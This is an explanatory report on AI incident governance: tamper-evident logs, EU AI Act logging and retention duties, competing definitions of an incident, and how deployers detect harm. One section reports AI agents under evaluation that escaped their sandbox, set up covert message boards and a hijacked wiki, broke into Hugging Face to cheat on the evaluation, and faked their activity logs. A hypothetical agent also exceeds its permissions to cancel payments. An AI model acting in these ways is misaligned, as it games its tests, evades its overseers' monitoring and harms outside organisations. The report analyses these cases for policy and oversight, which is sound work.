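An intact chain whose final hash matches an outside copy shows that nobody has changed the records since the keeper deposited that copy, but not that the records were true when written. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a log of this type, assumes that the software recorded events accurately. If the vendor's software writes the wrong model version, the chain will preserve the error.

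Someone can also delete the third record and its hash without breaking the chain, because the first two records still form a valid one. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the auditor knows from another source what the last hash should be.

The chain also does not show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the second, it also takes a forbidden action but does not log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor cannot establish from the log alone that the agent always followed the rules, although one reliably recorded violation is enough to show that it did not.

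The solution is a second record that the agent and its operators do not control. At the insurer, this could be the log of the mail system that sends decision letters. If the mail system sent 240 refusals and the AI system's log contains 236, four are missing from the log. Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the argument. A second record can also be incomplete, since the mail system would miss any refusal a clerk gave by telephone.

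The system in *No Decision Without a Record* prevents some omissions by permitting an action only after storing a record of it. With this system, the insurer could not send a refusal without logging it. But if the log failed, all 2,000 daily decisions would stop, and staff can handle only 500 by hand.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out which events serve the article's purposes.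 A system that logged every refusal but not the clauses it retrieved might or might not comply. The article does not require hash chains.

Technical standards may settle some of this. The draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log and which ones deployers need for monitoring, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 will set out common logging capabilities and a shared information model. Zhao reports that neither standard was final in September 2026.

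Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change this minimum. Under the European Commission text of Article 26, financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules must keep the logs with the documents those rules require.

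If the insurer's system is high-risk, these two articles together cover the vendor and the insurer. They do not cover the developer, which supplies the model but is not the provider of the finished system. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. A patient whose treatment request is refused in January and who goes to court in September could find that the vendor has lawfully deleted the log, unless a court would accept that a system for deciding such requests needs a longer period.

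### Keeping evidence and protecting privacy

The insurer's logs contain diagnoses, and deleting old entries limits how much can be leaked or misused. At 2,000 requests a day, a 30-day log contains 60,000 medical requests and a six-month log about 360,000. If all three companies keep copies, thieves could steal the data from any of them. The EU's privacy law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

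Some customers therefore sign "zero data retention" contracts, under which the company running the model stores none of their inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic offered these terms to approved customers. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies.

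With such a contract, the developer has nothing to examine when the patient complains, and it cannot check past cases to see whether other customers had the same problem. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers could limit the harm by setting strict rules for which customers qualify. Screening might keep out customers who intend misuse, but an honest insurer would pass it and still wrongly refuse 60 patients a day. Patients have reasons to want records both deleted and kept, because a record that could expose a patient's illness may also be the only proof that the system misread her policy.

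One partial solution is for the insurer to keep the full logs. It already has the patients' files, so the additional privacy risk is modest, and the developer can still delete everything. The vendor would have to pass on the retrieved clauses, tool results and any reasoning trace it receives. But the insurer would then control the evidence against itself. Depositing the latest hash with an outsider would make later changes detectable without revealing any medical details, though it would not help if the insurer lost the log.

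A second option is to delete logs after a short time unless someone orders companies to keep them. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. A 30-day period would be enough if the insurer discovered the fault after ten days. If it took 45 days, the logs for the first 15 days would be gone, along with the evidence of 900 wrong refusals and every log from before the update. The order to keep logs must also reach all three companies in time. Few rules would help with this. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance instruments and found that none fully specified what companies must keep when they stop an AI system.

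Redaction removes names and other identifying details before storage. It works poorly for the hip operation, because an investigator needs to read the doctor's notes, and a rare diagnosis and a date can identify a patient without a name. *aiAuthZ* instead encrypts the sensitive content and erases it after a set period, while keeping the hashes and the outcome of each decision. The chain still passes its checks, so an auditor can confirm that the system refused a request on a certain day, but can no longer tell from the log whether the refusal was right.

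These compromises matter mainly for records about patients. The model version, the standing instructions, the settings and the approval of the update usually contain no medical information, so the vendor and developer could keep them for years with little loss of privacy. An investigator could still match the refusals in the insurer's files to a model version, even if the developer had kept none of the requests.

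## What counts as an AI incident

Laws attach duties to the word "incident", so whether anyone examines the insurer's records may depend on whether its wrong refusals count as one. Sidhu and colleagues found that some definitions require actual harm while others include harm that nearly happened. The recent EU, Californian and New York laws define narrower terms, such as "serious incident", but not "incident" itself.

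### Hazard, near miss, incident and serious incident

A hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. The vendor's newly installed model version is a hazard even before it decides any requests. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, as when the system wrongly proposes to refuse a hip operation and a clerk notices the mistake before the refusal letter goes out. If the letter goes out and the patient has to wait in pain or pay for the operation herself, the event is an incident because the system has contributed to harm. The incident is serious if the harm is grave, for instance if she loses the ability to walk while she waits.

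### How five definitions differ

The AI Incident Database has one of the broadest definitions. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The harm need only be alleged because the editors work from public reports and do not rule on whether they are true. If a risk has not yet led to alleged harm or near harm, the editors file it as an "issue". Near harm requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerously moving robot meets this condition, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually does not.

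The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents, which cause harm, from AI hazards, which could cause it. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harms covered are injury to physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, including a near miss. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, classifies the company's warning as a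 hazard because no harm had yet occurred.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

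Near misses do not count. The third result does not have to be serious, whereas the OECD's definition of a serious incident requires a serious violation of rights. If the insurer's extra refusals went mainly to women and broke equality law, they could therefore be a serious incident under the Act even if nobody's health suffered much. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that this part of the definition is hard to apply, because somebody has to list all the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one and work out which signs of it a developer could observe in its data. The draft guidance announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes practical examples, which may make this easier.

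California's SB 53, a law on the most capable "frontier" models, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
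4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth event can count as an incident without any harm. To count as a catastrophe, an event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopted the Californian definition. An earlier version set its own threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

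NIST wrote the US government's voluntary guidance of October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance defines an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the rules or controls an operator has set to limit the task or ensure human oversight, whether or not harm results. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and the insurer's agent follows them, the result may be a cybersecurity incident, but it is not a control incident under the guidance. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a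 foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity that followed.

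The first signs had appeared during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. One OpenAI team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the managers who later handled the problem did not know about the message board the agents had created. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again.

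On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. Other agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

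The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but some had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

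Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. By then agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs that day, connected the events on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the public explanation of why the warnings in May had no effect comes mainly from OpenAI.

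A California emergency services official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agency later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Nobody was injured and no catastrophe occurred, which rules out the first three events in the law's definition. The fourth, which involves deceiving the developer, is arguable. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like such deception, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception. The state could reply that the behaviour still arose from an evaluation, or that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Neither quoted statement addresses the fourth event. California's attorney general nevertheless announced an investigation.

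*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in. The notification does not establish that the break-in was a serious incident under the AI Act. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Act's reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models begins only when a model is placed on the market, and the main model in the break-in never was.

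### Four cases under the five definitions

The first case in the table below is the insurer's 40 extra wrong refusals a day. In the second, the insurer's agent has permission only to read policies, but it finds a clerk's password, enters the payment system and cancels the day's payments to hospitals. A clerk restores them within the hour and every payment arrives on time. In the third, a clerk catches a wrong refusal before the patient hears about it.

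| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 extra wrong refusals a day | Incident, once public | Incident | Serious incident only if a patient's health suffers seriously or the refusals infringe fundamental rights law | No | No |
| Agent cancels payments without permission | Incident (near harm), once public | Hazard | No | No | Control incident, if significant |
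| Clerk catches a wrong refusal | Depends on why the clerk looked | Hazard | No | No | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Incident | Incident | Unclear | No, according to Californian officials | Control incident |

The extra refusals harm patients every day, but they are not a control incident, because the system stays within its assigned task and does it badly. The cancelled payments are probably a control incident, even though they harm nobody. The US guidance covers agents that escape their operators' control, so an insurer that used only the guidance's definition would miss most of the harm its system is likely to do.

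In the third case, if the clerk caught the error because the insurer requires every refusal to be reread, the safeguard worked as designed, and the database's editors would probably not call it near harm. They might if the clerk had opened the file by chance. This distinction doesn't matter under the OECD's definition, because the refusal could plausibly have led to harm either way.

Real agents have also broken rules without causing any measured harm. TNW reports that OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary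 scheme for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports.

### Whether unrealised harm counts

A developer can often see a dangerous event but not its consequences. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not of any attack that follows. In such cases, a definition that requires confirmed harm depends on a fact the developer cannot observe. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating an event before any harm is known if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

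The insurer's near misses would not qualify, because most wrong refusals are reversible and the insurer can see the decision and, with some effort, find out what happened to the patient.

A definition that requires actual harm is also hard to apply when working from public reports. Of 100 records that the AI Incident Database classified, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Editors who accepted only confirmed harm would have to leave out those 44 or guess which of them involved harm. A company with its own case files would have fewer unclear cases.

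### How much the AI must have contributed

Under the AI Incident Database's "but-for" test, an AI system counts as a cause of harm unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system does not have to be the only cause. If a clerk at the insurer approves the system's wrong refusal without reading the file, the clerk and the system have both contributed.

Whether a harm would have happened without the AI system can depend on what "without" means. Suppose that after an update, an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses 60 patients' requests a day. If the old version would have made 20 of the same mistakes, the update caused the other 40, so there is a two-thirds chance that it caused any one refusal picked at random from the 60. But compared with staff deciding every request by hand, the system caused all 60 except those that staff would also have wrongly refused.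 An investigator who asks only about the update can therefore find that it did not cause a refusal, even though the system as a whole did.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. A two-in-three chance of such a link would seem to be enough.

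Failures to prevent harm are harder to classify. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its internal systems flagged a user's violent conversations, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The AI Incident Database lists the case, but Gomez and colleagues excluded it when they tested their own criteria because they saw the AI as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as a cause of the shooting. If the allegation is true, the software did detect the danger and the company failed to act on the warning.

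### One fault at 1,000 deployers

Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count a failure that recurs, or one that harms many people through separate deployments of the same model. Suppose 1,000 insurers use the first vendor's system, and one faulty update causes 40 extra wrong refusals a day at each. A second vendor has ten unrelated faults, each causing the same number of extra wrong refusals a day at a different insurer.

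| Method of counting | First vendor | Second vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | 10 |
| Deployers affected | 1,000 | 10 |
| Extra wrong refusals per day | 40,000 | 400 |

The first vendor looks ten times safer if we count faults, but its customers wrongly refuse 100 times as many additional patients. The count is still useful to engineers, who have one fault to repair at the first vendor and ten at the second.

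Whether related harms count as one incident or many can also determine whether a law applies. SB 53 sets its 50-person threshold for "a single incident". If a fault otherwise within the law's scope seriously injured one person at each of 1,000 deployers, the injuries would exceed the threshold as one incident but not as 1,000 separate ones. DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, avoids this problem by requiring firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause.

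The AI Incident Database permits records at two levels. Atherton and McGregor call a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors may also record a whole campaign together with individual events inside it, if each event is worth finding separately. The same approach would suit the 1,000 insurers, with one record for the fault and a linked record for each insurer giving the number of patients affected. But someone, most likely the vendor, first has to notice that the failures share a cause.

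The end of an incident can be just as uncertain. The European Commission's reporting template includes an end date but doesn't define it, according to Sidhu and colleagues. At the insurer, that date could be the day the vendor restores the old model or the day the last wrongly refused patient gets treatment, perhaps months later.

### How small harms add up

The insurer's 600 wrong refusals in ten days might not include any that seriously injure a patient, but together they could cause a great deal of pain and expense. The OECD's definition of a serious incident includes a "series of events" so that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act and SB 53 contain no working procedure for combining smaller incidents in this way.

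They tested their own criteria, which group related events, on ten cases. One was the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. They judged that a single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the whole series would rate four or five. Grouping the images led to escalation under their framework. But by the scale's numerical descriptions, the case did not reach level four in any single category of harm. The result therefore depended partly on their judgement, and the scale had no way to combine moderate harm across several categories.

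Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. We cannot tell from this number alone whether the chatbot caused these problems, and the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot, is almost impossible to apply to a single conversation. If the presence of such users counted as an incident, the incident would never end. Gomez and colleagues propose treating an abnormal change as the reportable event, much as banks tolerate a certain level of fraud losses and escalate when losses exceed it.

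The insurer could adopt this method by setting a limit of 30 wrong refusals a day, above its usual 20. Wrong refusals after the update would exceed the limit at once. The usual 20 would never reach it, although they harm more than 7,000 patients a year. Such a limit can show that the system has got worse, but it does not justify treating the usual errors as acceptable or refusing those patients redress.

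### Arguments for narrow and broad definitions

Supporters of narrow definitions worry about the workload. If the insurer's clerks reread every refusal and overturned 60 a day, a definition that included every caught error would produce about 1,800 near misses a month from one company. Few authorities could read all those reports, and important ones might be missed. But errors with the same cause could be counted together, so the 40 that came from the update would be one near miss that happened many times.

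Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires, especially if they face fines. It is easier to establish whether 50 people were seriously injured than whether an event created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. But a clear rule can apply before any harm occurs, as the smallpox rule shows. Whether an AI agent entered another organisation's computer systems without permission would be about as easy to verify as an injury, and a rule based on that test would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

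California's legislators chose a narrower rule, weakening a provision on hacking so that companies must report it only when physical harm occurs, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. This spares the state many routine security reports. But GovAI argues that such limits can hide important safety failures from other developers, and recommends including near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

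The events before the break-in support GovAI's recommendation. An agent gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The US guidance did not yet exist, but under it this access could have counted as a control incident. A definition that required death or injury would have given OpenAI no reason to investigate. A broader definition would have helped prevent the attack only if it had made the team that saw the warning signs tell the people who could stop the evaluations.

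## How a deploying organisation can detect harm

The deployer has the case files, so it is better placed than the provider to establish that a particular decision was wrong. But nobody is rereading those files at the health insurer, whose system now wrongly refuses 60 patients a day instead of 20. The insurer could look for the fault in the patients' later histories, a sample of decisions, staff corrections, complaints and appeals, changes in the flow of requests and answers, or differences between groups of patients.

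### Checking what happened afterwards

An outcome check compares a decision with what happened afterwards. The insurer could find out which patients needed emergency care within three months of a refusal, or paid for the treatment themselves, and reread their files first. These patients would include some of those the refusals hurt most.

The method is slow, and the update causes 3,600 extra wrong refusals in 90 days. Outcomes don't reliably show whether a particular refusal was wrong, because a patient may get worse after being refused a treatment the policy excluded, or recover after a wrong refusal. The insurer also can't track outcomes for patients who move to a competitor.

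Outcome checks work better for predictions that soon prove right or wrong. A hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will return within a month can count the returns. But if nurses act on a correct warning and keep the patient well, the warning will look false.

### Reviewing a random sample of requests

Suppose staff draw 100 of the day's 2,000 requests at random, compare each decision with the patient's policy, and raise an alarm if they find five or more wrong refusals. If p is the share of all requests that the system wrongly refuses, and each draw is independent of the others, the chance of an alarm on any day is

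P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(100 − k), summed over k = 0 to 4

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. Before the update, p is 1% and the formula gives a 0.34% daily chance of a false alarm, or one in about 290 days. After the update, p is 3% and the daily chance of an alarm is 18%, so detection takes 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.5 days on average. In that time the update causes about 220 extra wrong refusals. In about one case in 20, staff would still have had no alarm after 15 days.

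A lower threshold finds the fault sooner but produces more false alarms.

| Wrong refusals that trigger an alarm | One false alarm in about | Average time to detection | Extra wrong refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 days | 1.7 days | 69 |
| 4 | 54 days | 2.8 days | 113 |
| 5 | 290 days | 5.5 days | 220 |
| 6 | 1,900 days | 12.4 days | 495 |

An alarm every 13 days might be tolerable if an investigation takes an hour, but staff who keep finding nothing may stop taking alarms seriously.

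The insurer is more likely to detect the update if staff total the wrong refusals every five days. With an alarm at 12 wrong refusals out of 500 requests, the chance of detecting the update within one five-day period is about 82%, compared with 63% for five separate daily alarms at the threshold of five. The five-day total also produces fewer false alarms, about one in 190 periods. However, a sudden, severe failure could go unnoticed until the fifth day, so the insurer should keep a daily alarm as well.

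All these figures assume that the reviewers never make mistakes. If they overlook a third of the wrong refusals, they will see a rate of 2% instead of 3%. The daily alarm at five will then take about 20 days to go off, by which time there will be almost 800 extra wrong refusals. Reviewers who read the system's reasons first may tend to agree with them, so the insurer could hide the system's decision and reasons until the reviewer has made their own decision.

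Reviewing also takes a lot of staff time. If a review takes as long as deciding a request by hand, 100 reviews take up a fifth of what the insurer's staff can do in a day.

### Reviewing only refusals

If the aim is to find wrong refusals, reviewing a random sample of requests wastes most of this effort. After the update, only about 12 of the 100 requests are refusals, so the reviewers spend the rest of their time on approvals.

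Suppose staff instead draw 100 refusals a day and raise an alarm if at least 19 are wrong. If 10% of refusals are wrong before the update and 25% after it, staff have about a 94% chance of detecting the update each day. Detection then takes about a day, by which time the update has caused 43 extra wrong refusals. False alarms come about once in 220 days if the draws are independent. They would be rarer in practice, because 100 is half of a normal day's refusals and staff would not draw the same one twice.

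The sample would look normal even if the next version began wrongly approving an operation that was dangerous for certain patients. It would also miss requests that the system never decided.

This check can miss even an increase in wrong refusals. If the system began to refuse 400 requests a day, 40 of them wrongly, the share of refusals that were wrong would still be 10%, although twice as many patients would be harmed. Staff therefore also need to watch the total number of refusals.

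The insurer could cover some of these gaps by reviewing 80 refusals and 20 approvals a day. With an alarm at 16 wrong refusals, it would still detect the update in just over a day, after about 45 extra wrong refusals. It would have a false alarm about once in 190 days. Reviewing 20 approvals a day would quickly reveal a large rise in wrong approvals, but not a small one.

### Counting staff overrides

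Many deployers have a person confirm the system's decisions. Suppose a clerk at the insurer must confirm every refusal and can change it to an approval. If clerks catch half of the wrong refusals, they will override 10 refusals a day before the update and 30 after it. The increase gives the insurer a clear warning without extra reviews, and half of the wrongly refused patients never receive a refusal letter.

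But the number of overrides depends on the clerks as well as the system. After the update, they have 240 refusals to confirm instead of 200. If they hurry and catch only one wrong refusal in six, they will still make 10 overrides a day. A manager would see no change in overrides, even though the number of patients who receive a wrong refusal would have risen from 10 a day to 50.

A fall in overrides is just as ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the clerks may have stopped reading. To tell the two apart, the insurer could mix a few test cases with known answers into the clerks' work and measure how many errors they catch. It would also have to reread some overrides, since a clerk may approve a treatment that the policy excludes.

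### Learning from complaints and appeals

Suppose 5% of refused patients appeal, whether or not the refusal was correct. The insurer receives 10 appeals a day before the update and 12 after it, a difference too small to stand out from ordinary daily variation. If staff decide the appeals correctly, the number that succeed rises from one a day to three, or from 10% of appeals to 25%. The insurer should therefore track the share of appeals that succeed as well as the number it receives.

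Appeals come late. If patients take three weeks to write, the update will have caused 840 extra wrong refusals before the first of these appeals reaches the insurer. The patients who appeal may also be unrepresentative. A patient who doesn't know that her policy covers the treatment has little reason to appeal, and a seriously ill patient may not have the strength. If the system made most of its mistakes with such patients, few of those mistakes would lead to appeals. The number of appeals can also rise for a good reason, for instance because the insurer has started to explain in its letters how to appeal.

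Complaints are nevertheless the only one of these signals that can reveal problems the insurer never thought to look for. Reviewers who compare refusals with policies won't discover that letters are going to old addresses, but a patient who never received one may call to ask what happened.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, in its answers, or in how the two are related. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI. They also report that practitioners have not settled how often to monitor or how much of the work to automate.

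The easiest output for the insurer to watch is the number of refusals. If the daily number otherwise varied only by chance, an alarm set at 240 refusals a day would go off falsely about once in 500 days. It would detect the update in about two days, after 80 extra wrong refusals. This is much faster than reviewing 100 random requests, and nobody has to read a file.

Real refusal counts also vary for other reasons, such as a new policy or a busy flu season, so the insurer would get more false alarms than this. The count also wouldn't change if an update added 40 wrong refusals and removed 40 correct ones. The alarm is most useful as a reason to reread that day's refusals.

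An insurer can detect some outside changes by monitoring the requests it receives. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 30% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 to write prior authorisation requests, which ask an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. When a large hospital adopts such a tool, the wording of hundreds of requests may change in a week. An insurer that tracks the wording would notice, but would still have to check whether its system handled the new requests correctly. This monitoring would miss the model update, because the update did not change the requests.

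The insurer could also resubmit the same set of old requests every night. A few answers may vary by chance, but if many suddenly change, the cause must be in the system rather than in new cases. This test could reveal an unannounced update. Like a test before release, it covers only the kinds of case it includes, and the vendor has to allow the extra traffic.

### Comparing groups of people

An average can hide harm to one group. If women and men each send 1,000 requests and all 40 extra wrong refusals go to women, the system refuses 14% of women's requests and 10% of men's. This gap alone is weak evidence of harm, because women and men ask for different treatments and may have different insurance policies.

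The reviewed refusals are more informative. Staff reviewing 100 refusals a day for five days would find about 104 wrong refusals among 292 women's (36%) and 21 among 208 men's (10%). A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Comparing groups cannot reveal harm that affects them all equally, and it requires the insurer to know who belongs to which group. The insurer probably records sex and age, but it may not have data on ethnicity or first language, and privacy law may restrict collecting them.

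Small groups are especially hard to monitor. If 1% of requests come from patients with a rare disease, a random daily sample of 100 requests includes one of them on average. Suppose the update made the system wrongly refuse one in ten of these patients. Staff would find such a case only about once every ten days, and a single case would not look like a pattern. The insurer would have to review this group's requests separately.

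Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the insurer compares 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The insurer should test any apparent difference again on new cases before drawing conclusions.

### How many US hospitals check their models

Some of the best evidence on whether deployers do this work comes from US hospitals, which use predictive models to estimate risks such as a patient deteriorating. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive, and 44% had checked for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. This means about 40% of all the hospitals surveyed used predictive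 models and had checked their accuracy on their own data.

Hospitals were more likely to make these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. A small organisation that buys a finished product may need local checks at least as much, because it knows less about how the product works. However, it has fewer people who can carry them out.

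*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey, in which hospitals reported how many of their models had undergone three kinds of check. The percentages below are for the 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models.

| Check made on most or all models | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on local data | 65.6% |
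| Bias on local data | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

Checking models for accuracy and bias seems to have become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* covers a somewhat different group of hospitals, those that had adopted machine learning. The share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

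These surveys probably overstate how much harm hospitals could detect. One person answered for each hospital, and only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, although Everson and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the hospitals that did not respond. The survey did not measure how good the checks were. A hospital that reviewed 100 cases once a year could give the same answer as one that did so every day. At the insurer, a single review of 100 random requests that raised an alarm at five wrong refusals would have an 18% chance of detecting the update.

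### What one hospital found when it checked

A well-known check of this kind tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, in 2018 and 2019.

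Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. A clinician who responded to every alert would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also calculated the model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83.

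In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results come from an older version at one medical centre, so they are weak evidence of how well Epic's current model works. But they show how much a deployer can learn by comparing predictions with its own records. Michigan Medicine could do this without seeing the model's code, though it needed researchers with the time and skill to define sepsis consistently and check tens of thousands of hospital stays. Many smaller hospitals would struggle to provide such researchers.

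### What businesses report about their own failures

Evidence from other industries is weaker. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells audits and certification, published a study of AI failures in October 2026. BSI's related November report, *Human by Design* (2026), repeats two of the study's findings, that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year and that 38% had an AI governance programme. The report draws on a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors, and the October figures probably come from the same poll.

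The 75% figure includes only failures that somebody noticed. A company that never checks its system may honestly report no failures. Better detection could therefore raise the figure even if the systems became safer. The other 25% may include companies with excellent systems as well as companies like the insurer, which has not yet discovered its problem.

*75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that 47% of the businesses in BSI's October study had a formal process for managing AI incidents. In BSI's 2025 poll, 29% had one and 32% had a process for logging problems or raising concerns, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*. The rise would be encouraging if BSI asked similar businesses the same question both times, but it is uncertain whether it did. A process for managing incidents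 also helps only after someone has detected one.

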